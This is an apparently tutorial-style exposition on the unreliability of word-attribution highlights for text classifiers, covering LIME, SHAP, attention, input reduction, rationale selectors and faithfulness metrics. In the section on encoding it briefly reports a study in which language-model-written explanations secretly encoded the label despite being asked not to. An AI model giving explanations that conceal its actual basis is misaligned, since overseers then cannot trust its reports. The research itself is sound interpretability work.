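Full stops, commas and function words such as "the" and "of" often get surprisingly high scores, while the words that carry the meaning may get low ones. In the syrup example, the full stop scored .15, more than "my", "did" or "syrup". A better display can't change these scores.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how common this is. They computed SHAP scores for a RoBERTa classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and scaled the scores so that the largest in the test set had a size of 1. Only 64% of stop words, which in their study include function words and punctuation, scored between −0.05 and 0.05, though one would expect them to score close to zero. The range that covered 90% of them ran from −0.07 to 0.12 on average.

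Stop words also made up 47.5% of the tokens in the sentences that Zhou and colleagues used to calculate these ranges. If a method picked its top ten tokens at random, nearly half would be stop words, so a few in a highlight are to be expected.

### Removing a function word damages the sentence

Zhou and colleagues found that the range of scores for stop words leans positive. They trace this to SHAP's masking. Masking stop words makes a sentence ungrammatical, and their classifier gave ungrammatical sentences more negative scores, so stop words got credit for keeping the sentence grammatical.

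Suppose a classifier scores "The plot is a delight" at .90 and "plot is a delight" at .85. Occlusion gives "The" a score of .05. That score correctly measures the effect of removing "The", but a reader who sees the word highlighted will probably think the classifier treats it as a sign of praise.

Punctuation doesn't always score high. Zhou and colleagues also applied LIME to a BERT classifier that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. 90% of the final question marks scored between −0.04 and 0.03 when the classifier answered no, and between −0.07 and 0.06 when it answered yes. Nearly every question in the data ends with a question mark, so the mark carries almost no information about the label.

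### Repeated evidence shrinks the score of every word that carries it

A word can also score low because other words in the text give the classifier the same evidence. Suppose a patient's comment contains "useless", "pointless", "ineffective", "failed" and "worse". The classifier's score for the label "did not help" is 1 if at least one of these words is present and 0 if none is. A comma elsewhere in the comment adds .08, so deleting the comma changes the score more than deleting any one of the five words.

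Occlusion gives each of the five words a score of 0, because removing any one of them leaves four others that are enough for the label. The comma gets .08 and ranks first. If LIME weights all versions of the text equally, it also ranks the comma above these words. A word such as "useless" matters only in the versions that lack the other four, which is one in 16, so its coefficient is .0625. Shapley values divide the credit equally, so each word gets .2 and ranks above the comma. But with 20 such words instead of five, each would get only .05 and rank below it.

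Together, the five words contribute more than twelve times as much as the comma, yet two of the three methods rank the comma first. This problem is probably worse in long documents, since a medical record or legal judgment often repeats the same point. LIME removes exact repetitions of a word together, so they don't split the credit, but synonyms do.

### Sampling noise grows with the length of the text

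The longer the text, the more coefficients LIME has to estimate from the same number of altered copies. With *n* copies, *T* distinct words, and each word present in about half the copies, ordinary least squares gives each coefficient a standard error of roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n - T}}$$

where *σ* is the typical gap between the classifier's score and the linear model's prediction. With 500 copies, the standard error is about .09*σ* for a text of 20 distinct words and .20*σ* for a text of 400. Once there are more distinct words than copies, the copies no longer determine the coefficients at all, and the result depends on the penalty that keeps the explanation short.

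Highlights make the noise worse because they show only the highest scores. Among 20 words that have no effect on the classifier, the highest score is typically a little under two standard errors above zero, and among 400 it is about three. The highest score that arises by chance therefore grows from about .17*σ* to about .59*σ*, while the real effects of individual words tend to shrink as the evidence is spread over more words. Words that score highly by chance can be anywhere in the text, so the highlighted words look scattered. Running more copies reduces the noise but takes more computing time.

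### Each position comes to hold information from other words

Each layer of a transformer mixes the tokens' internal states. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this goes in BERT, using 408 texts with an average length of 58 tokens. For each position *j*, they calculated how strongly its internal state $e_j$ responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, as a share of its response to all tokens:

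$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The original token at each position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

The original token's 10.7% share is still about six times the 1.7% it would have if all 58 tokens contributed equally. Brunner and colleagues could also identify the original token from 93% of the states in the last layer. Much of the rest of each state came from nearby words. These shares are calculated from gradients, so they describe responses to very small changes and may not match the effect of deleting a word.

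The mixing of information across tokens affects attention-based highlights most. If the last layer puts a large weight on position 12 and the token there is a comma, the software colours the comma. But the network's state at that position also contains information from the surrounding words, and the prediction may depend on those words instead. Occlusion and integrated gradients avoid this error because they change the input tokens themselves.

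### Attention can gather where it has no effect

BERT adds a marker to the start of each text and a separator to the end of each segment. Classifiers usually predict the label from the start marker's final state. Brunner and colleagues cite a finding by Clark and colleagues that the start marker attracts attention in early layers, separators in middle layers, and full stops and commas in deep layers. Clark and colleagues also suggested that attention to separators generally has no effect. One likely reason separators still attract attention is that the attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token provides useful information.

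A large attention weight can have no effect on the output. An attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations in each layer, outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one per token. Suppose the vectors are single numbers: 1 for "great", 2 for a comma and 3 for "film". The output is 2 with weights of .2, .6 and .2, and also with weights of .4, .2 and .4. The rest of the network receives the same number either way, although one heat map would show the comma as the most important token and the other as the least.

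Brunner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In BERT, the vectors that a head combines have at most 64 independent dimensions, so once a text is a few tokens longer than 64, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. They proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7, which still give an output of 2, and "film" now ranks above the comma.

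In BERT's effective attention, the peak on separators disappeared, and so did a sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Full stops and commas still received more effective attention than the two markers. Therefore, only some of the attention on punctuation affected what the network computed.

Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of all the layers together, doesn't solve this. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argue that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens because it assumes attention combines linearly across layers and doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Rollout also gives the same heat map for every label, so a comma would look equally important for "helped" and "did not help". Their alternative multiplies each attention weight's gradient for the chosen label by its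 relevance score, in the style of LRP. It then drops negative values, averages over the heads and combines the layers as rollout does. The resulting heat map is specific to the label but still doesn't show which words counted against it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating attention in simpler networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then combine what they read with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

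They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, *τ* between attention and gradients averaged .37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs. Attention agreed less with occlusion, at about .30. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, *τ* between attention and gradients was only .08 for one class and .13 for the other. Gradients and occlusion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

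Agreement was much higher in networks that process each word separately, between .65 and .81 on the classification tasks. This fits the mixing explanation, since the state at each position in those networks represents only the word there. *τ* can also be low because a long text has many unimportant words, which two methods may rank differently even if they agree on the few that matter.

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights at random, and they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the network's attention was on "waste". They found other weights that put the attention on "was" and produced the same output, .01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Random shuffling changed the output for this review by a median of only .006. *An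 Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated both tests on medical notes. It again found only modest agreement between attention and gradients, and alternative weights left most predictions unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged the conclusion in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They say the argument against attention rests on exclusivity, the idea that weights cannot explain a prediction if other weights would have produced it too. But an event can have more than one adequate explanation. They proposed another test, in which a much simpler network has to predict the label using the attention weights as a guide. According to Brunner and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter also found alternative weights easily, but these did worse than the original weights on this test.

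The two sets of results are compatible. The original weights contain more information than the alternative weights about which words are useful for the task, which is a reason to think attention isn't arbitrary. But someone who sees a highlighted "was" usually wants to know whether this particular prediction depended on it, and Jain and Wallace's tests show that this can't be determined from the weights alone. Brunner and colleagues also cite a study by Serrano and Smith in which setting attention weights to zero changed predictions sooner when the weights were ordered using gradients than when they were ordered by size.

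### LIME on hospital discharge summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined what LIME highlights in long medical texts. They used 467 discharge summaries from adults with kidney stones and trained ModernBERT, a recent transformer, to predict whether each patient's hospital stay was longer than the group's median. Some summaries had over a thousand tokens, and the classifier read at most the first 1,024.

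For 20 of the summaries, they removed LIME's top ten tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original label. Removing the first one or two tokens usually caused a sharp drop. Removals after the first three or four made little difference. Removing random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect.

LIME had therefore found some tokens that influenced the classifier, but most of the tokens in each top-ten list added little to the effect. Showing all ten in the same colour would be misleading. However, the levelling-off doesn't prove that the later tokens were unimportant in the original summary, because LIME calculated its scores for the intact text, and after four removals the classifier's input was different.

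Miok and colleagues also pooled the top ten tokens from each of 20 summaries and plotted the 20 that appeared most often. These included underscores, numbers and function words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out such tokens, the most frequent ones included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", which look much more like medical reasons.

They conclude that stopwords often dominate LIME's explanations, but they don't report how many of the 200 tokens were stopwords or symbols. Counting how often a token appears across summaries also favours common words. "And" could make the list for practically every summary, while "cystoscopy" can only make the lists for summaries that mention it. LIME itself may add to the effect, since removing every "and" can leave dozens of gaps in a summary, but removing "cystoscopy" might leave only one or two.

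Some of these tokens may also have been informative. "No" can reverse the meaning of a medical finding. The underscores probably mark where the hospital database blanked out names and dates to protect patients. A longer stay could well produce more dates and doctors' names, and so more underscores, which would give the classifier a rough measure of the length of stay. The study didn't test this or report which tokens caused the sharp drops in confidence. If they were underscores, the strange highlights were accurate.

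In the last test, Miok and colleagues invented a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and chest pain. LIME made 500 copies with random words missing, and 86 of them (17.2%) scored above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy scored 0.778 even though it was missing "kidney", "chest", "dyspnea" and most of its grammar. Some high-scoring copies had only ten tokens left.

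LIME fits its coefficients to scores like these, so the coefficients partly reflect how the classifier responds to broken text. The size of this problem is hard to judge because the study doesn't report a score for the intact note. If the intact note scored .95, a fall to .778 would be a sensible response to the missing words. The broken copy also kept "65-year-old", "diabetes" and "nitroglycerin", which might reasonably suggest a long stay. Even the intact note was unusual for this classifier, because all the patients in its data had kidney stones and the invented patient had none.

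The study is best read as a set of demonstrations because it covers only one attribution method, one classifier, two samples of 20 summaries and one invented note. It also doesn't report the accuracy of the classifier, which had only a few hundred summaries to learn from. If the classifier did little better than guessing, LIME may have had few meaningful words to find.

### Highlights for answers with a known source

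A highlight is easier to judge when we know where the output came from. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built such cases for language models that generate answers, not for classifiers that choose labels. One prompt states that the capital of Afghanistan is Valletta and then asks for the capital of Afghanistan. They kept only prompts whose added statement contradicted the answer the model gave without it. If the model then answers "Valletta", it must have taken the answer from the prompt.

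One study tested occlusion, integrated gradients, attention weights and a new method that shows the attention of one influential head. It counted a case as a failure if the model had copied the answer but none of the five highest-scoring tokens was part of it, and examined 50 random failures from each of four datasets.

In the two datasets with short contexts, which averaged about 40 tokens, roughly a third of the failures had their top scores on punctuation, stopwords or stock openings such as "Fact:". In the two datasets with long contexts, the scores fell on names or descriptions next to the answer in about half of the failures in one dataset and a third in the other. Question words such as "What" and "Who" also received high scores in about half of the failures in two datasets and a quarter in the other two.

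These are shares of the failures, not of all highlights. Generic tokens are also very common in the short prompts. The Afghanistan prompt has about 18 words and punctuation marks, and only five of them are "capital", "Afghanistan" or "Valletta". Even five tokens chosen at random would be mostly generic. A high score on a question word may also be correct, since changing the question can change the answer. Such a highlight doesn't show where the answer came from, but it may show something the model used.

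The one-third figure also doesn't carry over to text classifiers. An answer such as "Valletta" appears in the prompt, so a good highlight should clearly include it, but the text usually doesn't contain a label such as "negative", and the evidence for that label may be spread over many words.

Sun and colleagues also found that when a prompt contained two long passages with conflicting answers, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to score the later passage higher, while the two attention-based methods scored the earlier one higher. The pattern remained after they swapped the passages. They say it could reflect the models' real sensitivity to position, a bias in the methods, or both. But all four methods explained the same models, so the models alone can't account for the difference between the methods.

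### A highlighted comma can be an error or a discovery

A strange highlight may come from the attribution method or from the classifier. In the newsgroup example, the classifier had learned to rely on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which looked like noise. Punctuation can work the same way. Zhou and colleagues mention that exclamation marks might correlate with positive reviews in the training data, in which case a classifier could learn to use them as a shortcut.

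The .15 score for the full stop in the comment about the syrup could be accurate. Perhaps dissatisfied patients tended to write full sentences, while satisfied ones typed "works great" without a full stop, and a classifier trained on their comments learned that a full stop means "did not help". Or the classifier may ignore full stops, and the .15 is sampling noise or idle attention. The highlight would look the same in both cases. Software that hides punctuation would make both highlights look more sensible, but in the first case it would also hide a flaw in the classifier.

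## Does a nonsensical snippet show a bad explanation or a bad classifier?

Suppose two classifiers both label the comment "The syrup did not cure my ailments." as "did not help". Classifier A relies on "did not cure my ailments". Classifier B has learned the shortcut described above, that dissatisfied patients write full sentences, and relies on "The" and the full stop. An attribution method might return either set of tokens for either classifier, which gives four cases:

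| Case | Classifier | Snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and readable | A | "did not cure my ailments" |
| Faithful but unreadable | B | "The ." |
| Readable but unfaithful | B | "did not cure my ailments" |
| Neither | A | "The ." |

Someone who sees only the snippet "The ." can't tell whether it accurately explains classifier B or wrongly explains classifier A. B would need better training data, whereas if the classifier is A, it is fine and the attribution method is wrong. Readable snippets have the same problem, since "did not cure my ailments" accurately explains A but not B.

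Telling a bad explanation from a bad classifier takes evidence from outside the snippet. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", that evidence came from the training data, where the word appeared almost only in atheism posts. Without such evidence, the best guess depends on how often the classifier relies on odd tokens and how often the method reports them by mistake. Suppose a classifier relies on odd tokens for 10 comments out of 100, and the method reports all 10 correctly. If the method also returns odd tokens by mistake for 10 of the other 90 comments, only half of the odd snippets are faithful. If it makes that mistake for only one of the 90, then 10 of the 11 odd snippets are faithful.

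### Deleting the unimportant words

Attribution methods usually draw attention to the highest-scoring words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead kept deleting the lowest-scoring word to see what would remain. They call this input reduction:

1. Score each word by how much the network's confidence in its answer falls without that word, as in occlusion.
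2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the network on the shorter text. If the answer is the same, go back to step 1.
4. Stop when the next deletion would change the answer.

To save time, they estimated the scores in step 1 from gradients, which led to the same deletions as the full calculation. They also tried deleting up to five other low-scoring words at each step to find the shortest remainder.

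Feng and colleagues tested three tasks. In SQuAD, a network answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

On average only about two words remained, and they were often meaningless, although one would expect the most important words to survive. In one SQuAD paragraph, the inventor Nikola Tesla took money from John Jacob Astor IV for a lighting system and spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from .78 to .91. In an SNLI example, "Two man is dancing on the street"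 shrank to "dancing". The network still labelled this a contradiction of a sentence about a man and woman dancing in the street, though its confidence fell from .977 to .706. Across each dataset as a whole, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

People did much worse than the networks on the shortened texts. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the network had got right, then gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened texts to another. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score was 80.6 out of 100 with the originals and 31.7 with the shortened texts. Other workers saw each shortened text next to an equally short one made by random deletion, and their preferences split almost evenly.

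The remainders still contained some information. On SNLI, people's accuracy on the three labels averaged 47%, down from 69% with the full sentence but above the 33% they would average by guessing without reading, whichever label they favoured.

### Blaming the network

In some cases the fault clearly lies with the network. In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State before the Super Bowl and the Broncos practised at Stanford. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word was "Broncos". Deleting it makes the question unanswerable, but the network's confidence in "Stanford University" stayed at about 90%. A highlight that left "Broncos" uncoloured would look wrong to a reader but correctly show that the network hardly relied on the word.

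Feng and colleagues think the main cause is overconfidence. Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the right answer on complete texts, but doesn't train it to lower its confidence on fragments. Versions of the SQuAD network from earlier in training produced similar remainders, so training for too long doesn't fully explain the problem.

Their remedy was to train the networks further, on a mixture of ordinary texts and remainders, to maximise

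$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers *y* on ordinary texts *x*. The second rewards uncertainty about the remainders $\tilde{x}$, because the entropy *H* is highest when the network gives every answer the same probability. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The table gives human performance on SQuAD as F1 and all other results as percentages correct.

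| Task | Words left, before → after | People, full text | People, remainder before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 80.6 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 1.50 → 2.20 (all labels) | 76.4 | 27.7 → 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | | 55.4 | 52.7 → 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | | 76.2 | 60.6 → 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 76.1 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence was .52. The gains on SNLI were small. Training on randomly shortened texts instead of these remainders didn't make the remainders longer, so the choice of fragments mattered.

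The remedy changed the networks but not the reduction method, so at least part of the nonsense must have come from the networks. Their accuracy on ordinary texts changed by less than one percentage point on every task. That measure would therefore not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

The SQuAD result needs qualifying because the network still had the paragraph about Tesla as well as the word "Did", and that paragraph contains few other things he could have spent money on. A more recent study, *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), acknowledges this kind of limit when it tests the features that language models cite in recommending an adviser to a client. To see whether one client feature is enough, it replaces the other 17 with a placeholder but keeps the list of possible advisers, and it describes the result as sufficiency relative to that fixed context. An ordinary text classifier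 has no second input, so the problem doesn't arise there. Feng and colleagues report results similar to the SQuAD one for one such task, sentiment analysis.

### Finding every fragment that is enough

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for fragments under stricter rules. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of tokens that keeps the classifier's score at or above a threshold *τ* when all other tokens are missing. For one text, their method looks for a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that share no tokens and meet three conditions:

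1. Each subset scores at least *τ* by itself.
2. No smaller part of a subset does.
3. The tokens outside all the subsets score less than *τ* together.

The search masks the token whose loss lowers the score least, and repeats this until no tokens are left. It continues even after the score first drops below *τ*, where input reduction would stop, because the score can recover as the search masks more tokens. It then restores tokens in reverse order until the score reaches *τ*. After finding one subset, it masks that subset and searches the remaining tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, finding the first subset takes about 5,000 runs of the classifier. Trying every combination would be impossible, so the method guarantees a weaker form of the second condition, that removing any single token from a subset takes the score below *τ*.

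Carter and colleagues' method handles repeated evidence well. In the earlier comment with "useless" and four similar words, Shapley values divided the credit equally, which doesn't show that any one of the words was enough. This method would return five subsets of one word each. For a classifier that needs "not" and "cure" together, it would return both words as one subset.

One test of the method used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, to predict aroma ratings from beer reviews. One positive review had three separate subsets of words, each enough by itself to keep the prediction above the threshold. The same number of top-scoring words from LIME, integrated gradients or masking one word at a time often produced a prediction well below it. A snippet of top-scoring words may therefore not reproduce the label. This doesn't make the attribution scores wrong, because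 none of those three methods is designed to find words that are enough by themselves.

For some reviews, people had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. The LSTM often didn't make the same prediction from these sentences alone, so its prediction must have depended on other parts of the review too. A snippet of the marked sentences would be a readable and plausible but incomplete explanation of the classifier.

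Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, and it performed similarly. But the subsets from one network usually weren't enough for the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets were just "delicious" or "very nice". These are readable but still suggest a flaw, because general praise is weak evidence about aroma.

Feng and colleagues found much more agreement between networks. They took 50 SNLI remainders for each of the three labels and ran them through a second network, which gave the same label 81.3% of the time. If the second network had given every remainder the same default label, it would have matched only a third. Both networks may have learned the same word patterns, since SNLI's second sentences contain clues that let a network predict many labels without the first sentence. Some remainders that look like nonsense may therefore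 be shortcuts, which would make them informative about the classifier.

### Enough for the label, but not the reason

A classifier's confidence about a fragment on its own does not show that the fragment was the reason for its prediction on the full text. A simple example shows that a classifier can treat the same fragment differently when the rest of the text is present.

Suppose classifier C gives the label "did not help" a score of .95 if the text contains "not cure" or has fewer than three words, and .05 otherwise. The comment "The syrup did not cure my ailments" has seven words and scores .95. Deleting "not" or "cure" lowers the score to .05, while deleting any other word leaves it unchanged, so the classifier relies on "not cure" in the full comment.

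Input reduction nevertheless ends with a different word. If it breaks ties by deleting the earliest word, it first removes "The", "syrup", "did" and "my", which leaves "not cure ailments". All three remaining words now have an importance of 0, because all 28 fragments of one or two words score .95, even though "not cure" is the only pair that mattered. Input reduction then deletes "not" and "cure", leaving "ailments", which had no influence on the label of the full comment.

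Real networks show similar shifts. Feng and colleagues give the example of a question about a company that won a free advertisement, in which "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. Input reduction keeps the words that mattered in its last steps, which may not have mattered in the full text.

Carter and colleagues' method guards against default labels by returning no subset if the classifier makes the same decision with every token masked. It would therefore return nothing for classifier C. But it could still return a fragment that the classifier reacts to only when the rest of the text is missing.

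Another approach is to surround the fragment with realistic text. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses a definition from Dasgupta and colleagues that measures the probability of getting the same label when the fragment stays and the rest varies:

$$m = \Pr_{z}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the original text, and *z* is a text drawn at random from those that also contain the fragment. This avoids broken sentences, but a high *m* still doesn't show that the classifier uses the fragment. Suppose 95% of comments with the word "ailments" get the label "did not help" because patients mostly use the word in the phrase "did not cure my ailments". Then *m* is .95 for "ailments", even if the classifier ignores that word and responds only to "not cure".

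Deleting a fragment from the full text tests instead whether the classifier needed it. This gives the right answer for classifier C but fails for the comment with "useless" and its four synonyms, since deleting any one of the five words changes nothing. *Necessary or Sufficient?* scores necessity and sufficiency separately, which is sensible because a word can have either property without the other.

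Input reduction was first tested on LSTM-based networks, so the exact words left after reduction may differ for newer models. But the underlying weakness persists, since ModernBERT, a recent transformer, still made confident predictions on many of the broken clinical notes that Miok and colleagues gave it.

Training can make fragments less unfamiliar to a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to fill in masked words. Its developers say that it has therefore learned to represent missing information, so texts with masked words aren't off-distribution for it. Their claim concerns text generation. If a classifier trained this way saw only "ailments", its answer would be an informed guess from one word. That would be more meaningful than an accidental reaction to broken text, but it still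 wouldn't show how the classifier handled the full comment.

### When the choice of words gives away the label

Select-then-predict models can still have this problem. Although the predictor receives only the selected tokens, the selector reads the whole text and can encode the label in its choice of tokens.

Imagine a model for film reviews that may select only one token, and suppose every review contains both a comma and a full stop. The selector follows a simple code in which a comma means "negative" and a full stop means "positive":

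| Review | Selector's decision | Selected token | Predictor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is dull, and the cast looks lost. | Negative | , | Negative |
| The plot is clever, and the cast looks great. | Positive | . | Positive |

If the selector judges 95% of reviews correctly, the predictor can learn the code and reach 95% accuracy too. The predictor would then have labelled the first review negative because of the comma. But the comma wouldn't explain why the model as a whole gave that label, since "dull" and "lost" may have determined the selector's choice.

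Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise test for this. An explanation encodes the label if knowing that the selector chose these tokens helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows what the tokens are:

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Here *v* is the set of selected positions, *a* is the tokens found there, and $E_v = 1$ means that the selector chose exactly those positions. If half the reviews are negative, the chance of a negative label stays at 50% when we know only that a review contains a comma, but rises to 95% when we also know that the selector chose the comma.

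A selector can encode the label in a snippet that looks sensible. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, first describe a selector that picks the first word of positive texts and the first two words of negative ones. In their disguised version, an ordinary, opaque classifier decides the label from the full text, and the selector picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. These words look like a sensible rationale even if the classifier based its decision on something else. Puli and colleagues imagine a reviewer whose day was "terrible" and who found the film "not great". A selector could decide from "not great" that the review is negative, then show "terrible" because that word signals a bad review more strongly. The snippet would look plausible even though the word describes the reviewer's day.

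### How codes arise in training

Training can produce such a code without anyone programming it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train the selector and predictor together, with a penalty for selecting too much. It proves that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best solution under this training selects at most one feature. For a review with two possible labels, one token is enough to encode the label. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but it also rewards the model for replacing evidence with a code.

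Longer rationales allow more complicated codes. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words from a 20-word review, so the selector could also encode its confidence.

Jethani and colleagues' clearest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A method called L2X selected one pixel per picture, and its predictor identified the digit from that selection with 96.0% accuracy, even though one pixel can't show which of ten digits someone wrote. They then tested the same pixels with EVAL-X, a separate predictor that can't learn the selector's code because it is trained on random selections. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about chance. They also built a method called REAL-X, which trains its own predictor on random selections. That predictor reached 93.8% accuracy, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% on REAL-X's selections.

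These experiments used images and synthetic numerical data, so they don't show how often text models develop such codes. Training may also stop well short of the best solution. The two text models that Zheng and colleagues trained selected about a quarter of the words, so they hadn't collapsed into a one-token code, but a rationale of that length could still contain a code. Looking at the rationales didn't help people work out how the selector chose them. After seeing ten examples, graduate students tried to match patterns of selected words to pairs of nearly identical sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, which is close to chance.

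FRESH trains its scoring model and its second classifier separately, so training doesn't reward the scoring model for encoding the label in its choice of snippets. The second classifier could still rely on such a code, because it learns from the selected snippets and can pick up any pattern in how they were chosen.

### Partly hidden reasons

An explanation can also encode the label while showing tokens that matter. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is heads, and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* is tails. If an explanation shows *a* when *c* is heads and *b* when *c* is tails, a reader can use it to predict the label with 90% accuracy. But someone who knows only how *a* landed can reach just 70%, because half the time the label depends on *b* instead. The other 20 points come from *c*, which the explanation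 never shows.

The same thing could happen with a comment about two medicines under a heading that names the one to judge. The selector might use the heading to find the right sentence, then select only "worked". That word did matter, but the snippet would leave out the heading that made it relevant. In tests by Jethani and colleagues on data with a feature like coin *c*, three jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X selected it every time.

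EVAL-X detects some of these codes but not all. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label. That guarantee doesn't hold when the explanation has to be short, as most snippets do. In the coin example, if an explanation may show only one coin, the one that switches between *a* and *b* gets a higher EVAL-X score than one that always shows *c*. Puli and colleagues therefore developed another score, STRIPE-X, which always ranks explanations that don't encode above those that do. But a high rank on STRIPE-X doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. The explanation that always shows *c* ranks first, although *c* alone predicts the label no better than chance.

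*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* also used STRIPE-X to check explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. According to the abstract, these explanations encoded the label even though the prompt asked for ones that didn't.

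## How can one test whether the highlighted words are the ones the classifier used?

Researchers test this in two main ways. They can delete the highlighted words, run the classifier again and see how its output changes. Or they can train a classifier to rely on words they have chosen, then check whether the attribution method finds those words. Both tests provide evidence from the classifier itself, which someone looking at the snippet "The ." did not have.

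### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common deletion tests come from ERASER, a collection of datasets and measures that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let *f* be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label, *x* the full text and *r* the rationale. The two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

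Suppose a classifier gives "did not help" a probability of .90 for the full comment about the syrup, .30 for the comment without "did not cure my ailments", and .85 for those words alone. Comprehensiveness is .90 − .30 = .60, and sufficiency is .90 − .85 = .05. Both are good results, because the probability falls sharply when the rationale is removed and only slightly when everything else is removed.

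The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value means that the rationale is closer to sufficient. Some researchers therefore change the formula. A rationale that scores .05 under the original formula would score −.05 in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which reverses the subtraction, and .95 in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), which subtracts the difference from 1.

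These measures can help show which of the two classifiers the snippet "The ." came from. Deleting "The" and the full stop would barely affect classifier A, which relies on "did not cure my ailments", but would sharply lower the confidence of classifier B, which relies on the shortcut. A low comprehensiveness score is harder to interpret, because the text may contain synonyms of the deleted words, as in the comment with "useless".

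Longer rationales usually get better scores, so a fair comparison fixes the length. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) average each measure over rationales that cover 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. Comparing the scores with those of random words also helps. When Hsia and colleagues highlighted 10% of the tokens in film reviews, LIME's highlights scored .38 on comprehensiveness and random highlights scored .01.

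### The classifier never learned to read damaged text

Removing the rationale from a text usually makes it off-distribution. Hooker and colleagues objected that a drop in confidence might therefore come from this shift rather than from the lost information. Hase and colleagues find this version of the objection too weak. They argue that the cause of the drop is clear for any one trained classifier, because only the words changed.

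Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data, and the score only partly does. Training data contains no masked texts, so the classifier's response to them depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers the network started from.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves the same input every time, a lone mask symbol. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both give "delightful" a positive score of .95, but one gives the mask symbol .10 and the other .90. The comprehensiveness of "delightful" is then .85 for the first classifier and .05 for the second, although each real word gets the same score from both.

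As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including masked texts in training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. On texts with randomly removed tokens, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with standard training.

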